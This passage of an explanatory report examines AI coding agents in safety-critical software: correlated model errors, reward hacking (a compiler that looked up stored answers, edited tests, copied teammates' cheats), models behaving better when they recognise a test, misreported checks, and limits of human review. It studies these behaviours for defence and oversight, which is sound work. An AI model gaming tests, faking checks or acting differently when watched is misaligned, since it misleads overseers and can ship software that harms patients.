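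Nogueira and colleagues also examined roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most made the same underlying error of relying on overall measurements, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Two programs can therefore fail on different tests because of the same underlying error.

The study did not include the largest models, and contest problems are shorter and clearer than most real requirements. The researchers argue that models' errors are even less likely to be independent on messier work. That is plausible, because vague requirements give models more opportunities to make the same wrong assumption, but the researchers did not test this claim.

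### Similar mistakes from different suppliers

Two studies from 2025 compared models on questions with known answers instead of on code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match 33% of the time.

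Models from the same company shared more errors, but models from different companies could also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and a model from Writer, another company, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A buyer who compared the two models' answers to find mistakes would have missed almost all of the questions that both got wrong.

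In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The researchers also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key, and the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, one Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time, but those of a more accurate Llama model only 67% of the time.

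Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' errors in code overlapped less with those of other models. The difference may come from the test material. Strong models get most multiple-choice questions right, and some of their remaining "errors" may be correct answers marked wrong by a faulty answer key, which would make all good models seem to make the same mistake. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, many of the shared faults were simple ones that the strongest models avoided. Neither result establishes how often the strongest models of late 2026 make the same mistakes on safety-critical requirements.

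### When a different model helps

A second model can catch errors either because it makes fewer mistakes or because it makes different ones. In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated these two effects. They studied pairs of models that each judged whether the same statements were true. If the models wrongly accept a false statement with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

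P(both accept it) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap expected if errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. The table applies the formula to made-up pairs.

| First model's error rate | Second model's error rate | Correlation of errors | Both accept a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
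| 20% | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |
| 15% | 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Replacing the second model with one that is equally accurate but less similar to the first helps a little (second row). If the replacement is also less accurate, the pair does worse than the original pair (third row). Making both models more accurate helps most (fourth row).

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families on statements from five collections. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict on each statement from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models judged statements rather than code,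 and their error rates were far higher than safety-critical work would allow.

Correlation matters much more when errors are rare. If each model wrongly accepts one false statement in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false statement once in a million. With a correlation of 0.26, both will do so about 260 times in a million, so almost all of the remaining risk comes from the correlation. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would lower that risk by more than a quarter. Using different models may therefore help more in a well-run avionics project than Gorbett and colleagues' averages suggest, provided the second model is about as accurate as the first.

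A different model is most likely to help with mistakes that only one system makes, like those of the program that failed on 10,469 inputs. It is less likely to help with a requirement that many models find hard, such as the circle condition. In one experiment, testing with another provider's model detected no more faults than testing with the same provider's. A company therefore needs to measure how much a particular pair of models' errors overlap on requirements like its own, including hard ones with known answers. It can't infer this from the suppliers' names or general accuracy scores.

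Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they must both be wrong about the same one. An engineer could similarly ask models whether the ice caption should be on when both detectors report ice, and then whether it should be off. This method catches only models that contradict themselves, so it can't distinguish two models that consistently give the same wrong answer from two that are right.

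When programs disagree, investigating the disagreement is also more useful than taking a majority vote. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 27 of the 48 programs were right on every input, so comparing any of them with a program that had the circle fault would eventually have shown a difference. A vote among three programs could still have chosen the wrong answer. An engineer who investigated the disagreement could have worked out which circle the specification called for and corrected every program that used the other one.

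## AI agents that pass the tests without meeting the requirement

When two AI systems misread a requirement in the same way, their code and tests can agree but both be wrong. A coding agent can also read a requirement correctly and still deliver a program that violates it, because the agent works until the tests pass, and a program can pass them without meeting the requirement. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for.

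Suppose the agent writing the infusion pump's software can see a test in which a patient presses the button at 1:50 and 2:05, and the pump should refuse the second press. A correct program adds up the doses from the previous sixty minutes. The agent could instead write a rule that refuses any press within 20 minutes of the last dose. That rule passes the test, but the pump would still give 10 mg at 1:50 and another 10 mg at 2:15. Cruder shortcuts include writing code that detects the test and returns the expected answer, and changing the test itself.

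### Why repeated attempts weaken the evidence

Sion and April point out that when a passing result ends the agent's work, the tests act as a reward. The agent can stop at any program that passes, and far more programs pass than satisfy the specification, because the tests cover only a small part of the possible inputs.

Each new attempt is another chance of a lucky pass. Suppose a wrong program has a 1% chance of passing all the tests. If a programmer writes one program and it passes, luck is an unlikely explanation. If an agent tries 100 different wrong programs, and their chances are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is

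1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Agents use each test failure to decide what to change next, which leads to both real corrections and changes that only satisfy the test. A passing result does not show how many attempts the agent made.

Hidden tests, which the agent never sees, keep their value as evidence. Researchers can therefore measure how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

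Both sets of tests must come from the same specification, or the gap could mean only that the hidden tests are more demanding. Sion and April use a stricter version, which compares the chance that a program passes every visible test with the chance that it passes every hidden one. That version suits a pump better because a single failure could mean an overdose. By the first formula, a program that passes all its visible tests and 298 of 299 hidden ones has a gap of only a third of a percentage point.

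### How the gap grows with the program

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification required. The study covered about 2,000 runs of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and a third agent with several other models.

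In most settings, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but many fewer of the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates averaged 43 to 48 percentage points for Claude Code, depending on how the surrounding software chose which attempts to develop further. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in task size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model eliminated the gap entirely.

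Codex produced a C compiler that stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software kept the lookup version because it selected programs by their score on the visible tests.

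Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping records could not use the results of its code for joining tables. The researchers count all these failures as reward hacking, which stretches the term, since many are unfinished engineering. But the visible test results are as misleading in those cases as in deliberate exploits for someone deciding whether to release the program.

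Agents did not reliably close the gap by working longer on a program. In an earlier version of the study, agents tried to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The share that improved on the visible measure exceeded the share that improved in realistic use by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 after 100. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9 but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task.

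Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler had already passed a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. It passed 98% of the visible tests but 83% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that it wrongly accepted because the standard suite had not covered them. An avionics team would be more likely to notice this problem, since DO-178C calls for robustness tests with abnormal inputs.

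### Tests that contradict the specification

A gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests can come from weak engineering, so it can't show how often agents knowingly take shortcuts. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed that ambiguity by making the tests for existing programming problems wrong, either by changing one expected result or by adding a test that contradicted another. A correct program had to fail these tests, so any pass meant the agent had taken a shortcut.

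The models had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. They could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed. The eight models included GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025.

On faults from real Python projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems that had one altered result. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. On short contest problems with one altered result, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. No program that meets the requirement can pass these tests, so the rates don't show how often the models take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. However, real projects do sometimes have faulty tests, and an agent that can't find a real solution to a hard problem can likewise pass only by taking a shortcut.

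The researchers then changed the working conditions:

- **Instructions:** On contradictory contest problems, the strictest wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3's only from above 85% to 33%.
- **Repeated attempts:** Allowing several submissions raised the average rate on the project problems with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. It also raised honest success on the original problems from 80% to 83%.
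- **A way to stop:** Letting the model end the task by asking for a person cut GPT-5's rate on those project problems from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped Opus 4.1 much less.
- **Access to tests:** Hiding the tests cut the rate nearly to zero but also reduced success on the original problems. Making them read-only stopped the models from editing them but left other shortcuts open.

The option to stop is easy to add, and it fits how a safety-critical project should handle a faulty test. An engineer who finds one is supposed to report it, and an agent needs an equally acceptable way to finish without passing the test.

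### Are the newest models better?

Models released in 2026 generally take fewer shortcuts than their predecessors. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of model tests, gives Anthropic's results for impossible coding problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes very hard security tasks in which the model could attack the test equipment instead of solving the problem. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from an independent benchmark that tempts models to take shortcuts.

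| Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20% |
| Attacks on the test equipment | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Independent benchmark of shortcuts | Claude Opus 5.5: about 30% | Claude Fable 5.2: about 10% |

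Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because each test encourages cheating in different ways. The figures for Mythos Preview date from April 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's November system card for Mythos 5.2 covers impossible tasks again. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat.

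Some of the decline may reflect models recognizing tests. When peralice added a line telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark, its rate in one environment fell from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small, and peralice calls the findings tentative, but Anthropic's own audits offer similar evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored high for treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. These scores don't measure whether the models would have behaved worse otherwise.

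In a more realistic evaluation, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover many behaviors unrelated to tests, such as using access without clear approval. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra, including by claiming to have done checks that it had not done. OpenAI warns that a model with no observed failures in one test may still be unreliable elsewhere.

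The decline is probably real, but the published rates may understate the rate in ordinary work. A company that uses an older or cheaper model may still get the higher rate.

### Copying a teammate's shortcut

Most of these tests examine one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on teams of agents, with about 20,000 agent sessions. The agents received ImpossibleBench problems, each with one wrong expected result, and instructions not to bypass the tests. Each team member could open a shared file with its teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not.

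Most of the experiments used a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. The instructions alone could also lead agents to cheat. Of 68 single agents that read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence.

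Catching a cheat did not reliably stop agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the shared file still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. When an honest teammate warned against the cheat, 20% of agents cheated if the warning came before the cheat was accepted, compared with 82% if it came after.

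The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments used only one kind of task, in which every honest program failed, so the 94% figure does not predict what would happen in a normal project.

Vaid's results give reasons for caution when one agent builds software and another tests it in the same workspace, although Vaid did not study such teams. The builder can see the tester's tests and fit the code to them. The tester can see code that the project has already accepted, and may treat a shortcut in it as permitted. Starting a fresh session seems to help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation. New agents that received only the first agent's notes cheated on 39%, close to the 32% rate without any earlier cheat.

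Safety-critical projects normally keep records of rejected work and known problems. Vaid's results suggest that projects should store those records where auditors can read them but coding agents can't. Vaid also recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

### What certification checks would catch

Safety-critical projects use configuration control, which keeps an approved version of each item and records every later change and who approved it. Configuration control and the reviews and traceability links that DO-178C requires would together expose some shortcuts much more reliably than others.

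| Shortcut | What should expose or prevent it | How it could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or deleting an approved test | Configuration control, or tests the agent can't edit | Someone approves the change without reading it |
| Writing a weak test from the start | Independent review of tests against requirements | There is no earlier version to compare |
| Code that recognizes the test inputs | Code review, or tracing code back to requirements | The code carries a link to a real requirement |
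| Code that works only for the tested cases | Hidden tests, or careful code review | It looks like an ordinary solution |
| Weakening a low-level requirement to match the code | Independent comparison with the high-level requirement | The same agent makes the comparison |
| Reporting a test that never ran | Another person reruns the tests | Reviewers read only the report |

Edited tests are the easiest shortcut to catch. On ImpossibleBench's project problems with contradictory tests, they accounted for more than 79% of the Claude models' shortcuts. OpenAI's models used a wider mix of shortcuts, and read-only tests and configuration control would not stop many of these because they are in the code itself.

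Structural coverage would not help much in finding shortcuts in the code. The pump's 20-minute rule runs during the test, so a coverage tool counts it as tested, and its link to the hourly limit looks normal. A reviewer who compared "20 minutes" with "any one-hour period" would find the fault at once, but the same kind of rule would be much harder to spot among thousands of lines.

Independent review is the main defense against code that passes the tests without meeting the requirement, but neither DO-178C at Level C nor IEC 62304 requires independent code review. An AI reviewer is only a partial substitute. Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86–89% of the shortcuts in short programs but only 42–65% in larger projects.

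None of these experiments used certified avionics, medical or weapons software. SpecBench's tasks were general-purpose programs such as databases and compilers, and the others mostly used contest problems, open-source projects or security exercises. The results show that agents can take these shortcuts, but not how often they would do so under a regulator's rules or how often the resulting software would be approved.

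People have deliberately built regulated software to pass a test without meeting the requirement. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only then. The cars passed in the laboratory, but researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess pollution by measuring the exhaust on the road.

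## Human review and the knowledge gained by writing tests

When AI writes both the code and the tests, the usual safeguard is to have a person approve the result. The Pentagon's 2026 instruction, for example, requires this for AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The reviewer needs enough time to read the code and tests, and enough knowledge of the system to see what is wrong with them. Test engineers have traditionally gained much of that knowledge by writing tests.

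### What engineers learn from writing a test

A requirement can look clear until somebody has to write down the expected result of a test. For example, an hourly dose limit on a patient-controlled drug pump doesn't specify what should happen if the patient presses the button exactly sixty minutes after the last dose, or whether the pump must keep its record of earlier doses when a nurse turns it off and on again. An engineer who writes either test has to ask somebody, and the answer may change the requirement as well as the code. A language model can choose an answer without asking, so the test contains a design decision that no person made.

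In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) traced the causes of 209 safety-related errors that engineers found late in the testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. When the software did the wrong thing, left out a necessary operation or used a wrong limit, the main cause was that somebody had not recognized or understood a requirement. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of those errors. Faults in the connections between components came mostly from poor communication between teams, such as programmers and systems engineers.

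In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski studied problem reports from eight NASA missions. They read 326 reports from testing the twin Mars Exploration Rovers and 189 critical reports from seven missions already in flight. In 65 of the test reports and 25 of the flight reports, people had discovered a new requirement or a misunderstanding of an existing one.

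| What people discovered, and the response | Testing | In flight |
|---|---|---|
| New requirement; changed the software | 35 | 11 |
| New requirement; changed an operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Misunderstanding; corrected the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| Misunderstanding; changed nothing | 22 | 4 |

The last row covers cases where the software was right and the tester was wrong. These cases are still useful because, as Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, whatever surprises a tester may later surprise an operator. One tester expected a component to reject commands sent while it was off. Instead, it carried them out when it restarted. This behavior matched the specification, but an operator who didn't know about it could have caused a serious problem. An AI that took its expected result from the specification would have written a test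 that passed, and nobody would have filed a report.

These reports don't separate what people learned by writing tests from what they learned by running them. Many of the new requirements concerned timing between software and hardware, and automated tests on the real equipment might have exposed some of those too. An AI can also list ambiguities if asked, though a person still has to resolve them.

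Experience from testing also helps engineers investigate accidents. An engineer who had tested the Therac-25 by entering corrections quickly would have known where to look for the cause of the overdoses in Texas. Lutz and Mikulski recommend adding recurring misunderstandings to inspection checklists and test cases so that the next project benefits.

### How much a person can read

The Personal Software Process, a method for improving individual programmers' work, recommends reviewing no more than 200 lines of code an hour. At that rate, programmers found more than half of the defects in their code. *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (Honfi and Micskei, 2017) found that judging each test took about two minutes on average.

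Suppose an agent writes 12,000 lines of code for the pump and 3,000 tests:

- reading the code: 12,000 / 200 = 60 hours
- judging the tests: 3,000 × 2 minutes = 100 hours

A reviewer who can read carefully for 20 hours a week will need eight weeks to complete the 160 hours. If a manager allows one week, the reviewer will have to read 1,600 lines an hour and spend 15 seconds on each test. At 200 lines an hour, the 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote would take 930 hours to read once, not counting its tests.

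Companies have put such effort into review before. A typical release of Lucent Technologies' 5ESS telephone switch, with about half a million new or changed lines, could require roughly 1,500 inspections, each with four or more people. But programmers needed far longer to write those lines than to inspect them. When a coding agent writes the code, review takes most of the time, so it is the obvious place to save time.

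Surveys suggest that many developers already read AI-written code selectively. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of 116 respondents reported thoroughly reading every line before running it, and 21% had a colleague review it. All but one had accepted AI code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. The respondents were general software developers describing their own habits, and a Level A avionics team would have to do more.

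Using AI to review AI-written code doesn't clearly help reviewers keep up. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the volume of AI-written changes leads reviewers to adopt AI tools, but those who adopt them report no less difficulty keeping up. Some 46% worried that over-reliance on AI would make reviews shallower. The developers suggested remedies for the other severe problems they reported, such as imprecise comments, but none for this one.

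### Recognizing a wrong test

More time would help only if reviewers can recognize a wrong test when they read it. Honfi and Micskei gave each of 54 graduate students 15 tests that a conventional tool had generated from code with planted faults. The tool recorded whatever the code did as the expected result, much as language models often do. The students could run the tests and read comments describing the correct behavior. Only two judged all 15 tests correctly. The median student accepted 33% of the tests that encoded a fault and rejected 25% of the correct ones.

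Those error rates would be a bigger problem in practice than they look, because most tests in a real project are correct. Suppose 30 of the pump's 3,000 tests encode a fault. A reviewer with the students' error rates would catch 20 of them and miss 10, but would also reject about 740 good tests. Fewer than 3% of the rejected tests would contain a fault, and after investigating so many false alarms, the reviewer would probably become less suspicious.

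Professional programmers also struggled in a more recent experiment, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026). The participants were 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each saw ten short functions, each with a description and an AI-written assertion, a statement that should be true of every correct output. They correctly judged 74% of the right assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident about both kinds, at around 4 on a five-point scale. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted who would do better.

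One function was supposed to list the items that two lists have in common, each only once. The wrong assertion kept duplicates, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required two 1s, and a correct function would have failed the test. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion noticed the error.

Adding a plain-English explanation did not improve the programmers' judgment overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion checked, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with none. An AI-written summary attached to each of the pump's tests could therefore make reviewers feel safer approving the tests without making approval any safer.

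The assertions came from older models, and every wrong one rejected some correct output. Such an assertion would eventually fail on correct code, and somebody would investigate. It is dangerous when the AI has written the code from the same misreading, because the faulty code can then pass the test. The programmers also took longer on average to catch a wrong assertion (123 seconds) than to accept one (97 seconds), which is another reason not to plan on 15 seconds per test.

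In a follow-up, ten people explained their reasoning aloud. When they judged an assertion wrong, they had usually worked through an input that would break it. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. A project could require reviewers to write down such an input for each important test they approve, which would also leave evidence that they had thought about the test.

### Relying on the machine

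Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice even when one has the information to see that it is wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people are poor at supervising automatic systems, using examples from chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Even a motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

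Bainbridge's points about speed matter less in code review than in a control room, because a reviewer can stop, run the program and come back the next day. Her point about rare events becomes more important as AI improves and mistakes become rarer. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every tenth test stays alert, but one who has approved 2,000 good tests in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

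*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) offers some direct evidence from a controlled study of code review, in which expert developers received AI-written reviews along with the code. They found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments drew their attention to the places it mentioned. If an AI reviewer misses the pump's clock-hour error, its comments may lead the human reviewer to miss it too by drawing attention to other parts of the code.

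How often this happens with safety-critical software is largely unmeasured. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers of AI-written changes and calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue, because its own data are self-reported.

### Does AI help people learn less?

Reviewers need knowledge that people who delegate the work may never acquire. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, and all then took a quiz without it. Anthropic, where the research took place, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

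Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and the four who had it write everything averaged 39%. These groups are very small and people chose their own approach, so better programmers may have been more likely to ask only about concepts.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) found a similar pattern among 55 first-year students who wrote short C programs with either ChatGPT or a web search.

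| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The effect may extend beyond programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. Those who had used AI did worse and gave up more readily once they had to work without it.

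But using AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained after a week. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had it write text lost their gains when they worked without it.

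These trials lasted only hours or days, and none involved experienced verification engineers. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results don't establish a lasting loss of skill. An engineer with twenty years of practice won't forget how to test because an AI drafts the tests for one project.

The trials are more relevant to what that engineer learns about each new system. A new flight computer is unfamiliar to everyone at first, as the Python library was. Of Shen and Tamkin's 52 participants, 29 had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior. The AI group scored lower on average at every level of experience. Experienced engineers who delegate the tests will therefore probably know less about the particular system, even if their general skills remain intact.

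The longer-term concern is who will replace reviewers who learned by writing tests themselves. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that automated plants relied on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) makes the same argument about software. It cites payroll data in which employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew. AI is only one possible cause. Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. The equivalent for a test team would be to write some tests without AI, starting with the requirements that would be most dangerous to get wrong.

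### The case for letting AI write the tests

People also write poor tests. Salman and colleagues found that human testers favor cases that confirm the code works. Testers also get tired. Kaufman and Murali limited each programmer to ten assertions because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after that. An AI can apply the same check consistently across thousands of tests.

AI support can also improve the results. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), 31 people with AI support wrote 1,780 tests, which caught 33 different planted defects. A group that had worked by hand in an earlier experiment wrote 1,301 tests, which caught 24. The comparison was not randomized, so other differences between the groups may have contributed, but these figures give little support to the claim that hand-written tests are safer.

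The best argument for AI is that engineers can spend the time it saves on more useful work. *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025) suggests that developers who hand repetitive work to AI can spend more time on planning. If the pump's test engineer no longer had to type 3,000 tests, they could spend a few days asking nurses how they change the drug bag or whether they turn the pump off between patients. Lutz's findings suggest that these conversations would prevent more serious faults than another thousand tests of requirements that are already clear.

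That benefit depends on engineers spending the time on requirements. A company that bought the AI to cut costs may instead reduce the test team, and the remaining engineers would spend their days approving output. Reviewers would also have more time for questions about requirements if they had less to read, such as a short contract that states what each part of the program must do.

### Who answers for a signature

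Companies and developers, not the AI, remain responsible even when nobody has read all the evidence. The FDA holds the device manufacturer responsible, the FAA holds the aviation company responsible, and the Pentagon's instruction keeps its developers accountable. Within a company, it can be less clear who is responsible. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* distinguishes the AI's contribution from the roles of the people who prompt for, validate, submit or maintain it. On a large project these could be four different people, each assuming that another has read the tests. The project should decide in advance which of them will sign and what that person must examine before signing.

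A reviewer's signature shows who is accountable for the tests, but it adds no evidence about the software if the reviewer hasn't read them. In avionics, it can also hide a breach of the rules. If a reviewer signs for 3,000 generated tests after reading only 300, the company has relied on an unqualified tool for the other 2,700.

Reading a sample can still be worthwhile if the reviewer records how many tests were read and what was found. Suppose the pump's reviewer picks 300 tests at random, spends ten hours on them and finds nothing wrong. A reviewer who catches every wrong test could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the tests are wrong, or 30 of the 3,000. One who misses a third of the wrong tests, like the median student in Honfi and Micskei's experiment, could claim only about 1.5%, or 45 tests. A manager deciding whether to release the pump could weigh that figure against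 the harm of an overdose, but not if the record contains only the word "approved".

The person who signs also needs the authority to refuse and enough time to find reasons for refusing. Bainbridge described monitoring a machine as a "very boring but very responsible" job, with no opportunity to gain or keep the skills it requires. An engineer who has until Friday to approve material that would take eight weeks to read is in that position. If the software later harms a patient, an investigation that blames only the engineer will overlook the role of the manager who set the deadline.

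## Ways to keep checks independent when AI does the work

An engineer who must approve 3,000 tests by Friday needs evidence that doesn't depend on reading them all, and it shouldn't come from the agent that wrote the code. A project can get this evidence from a separate verifier, mutation testing or formal proof. It can also change how a team of agents divides responsibility for safety. All of these methods leave some shared mistakes undetected.

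### A verifier that starts from the specification

Sion and April propose that a builder agent write the program, a verifier agent produce evidence about it, and a person decide what the evidence must show and whether it is good enough for release.

The person works mainly from a "Verification Contract", which they approve before any code exists. For each requirement, the contract lists claims that a test could disprove, the evidence needed for each claim, and any open questions. For the infusion pump, one claim might be that no sequence of button presses delivers more than 10 mg in any sixty minutes. The evidence might be tests of thousands of random sequences, and an open question might be whether the record of past doses survives a power cut. The contract's length depends on the number of requirements and risks, not the amount of code, so a person could still read it after an agent had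 written 12,000 lines.

The verifier works in two phases. In Phase A it sees the specification, the contract and the names of the functions it can call, but not the code. It writes tests, which the project then freezes. In Phase B it can read the code but not change it, and it adds tests where the first set looks weak. When a test fails, the builder learns the input, what the program did and which claim the behavior violated. The builder never receives the test itself or a suggested repair, which makes it harder to fit the code to the tests.

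Sion and April tried the two phases, but not the contract, on three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room booking, and one for equipment loans. They wrote the first themselves and had models from Mistral and Qwen write the other two. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, made no mistakes in its programs, so they measured detection on 46 planted faults. Each fault was a small change that made a correct program violate the specification while still passing a few basic tests. The last column counts tokens, the word fragments that suppliers use to measure and charge for model use.

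| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Tests with a wrong expected result | Extra tokens per service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% | None |
| Same model, fresh session, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% | 67,000 |
| Same model, fresh session, specification and code | 93.7% | 1.0% | 76,000 |
| Same model, fresh session, both phases | 95.4% | 0.7% | 126,000 |
| Another provider's model (GPT-5.5), both phases | 85.1% | 2.3% | 70,000 |

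The builder typically missed faults in subtle cases that its own code handled correctly but its tests left out. In the payments service, for example, each request carries a label so that repeating the request doesn't charge the user twice. One planted fault tied the label to the login session instead of the user. The builder's tests had ten chances to catch this fault or a similar one and missed every time, while the two-phase verifier caught them six times.

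The two-phase verifier did better on 11 of the 46 faults, the builder did better on one, and the two did equally well on the other 34. The result is statistically significant, but it rests on few faults, and there was no difference on the loans service. Besides having a fresh view, the verifier did extra work, and in Phase B it received mutants that its tests had missed and could add tests to catch them. Some of the improvement may come from these advantages.

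More importantly, the builder never misread the specification, so the experiment can't show whether a fresh session of the same model would catch a misreading. This probably also explains why seeing the code did no harm. Models copied mistakes from faulty code in the Python experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, but the builder's code had none.

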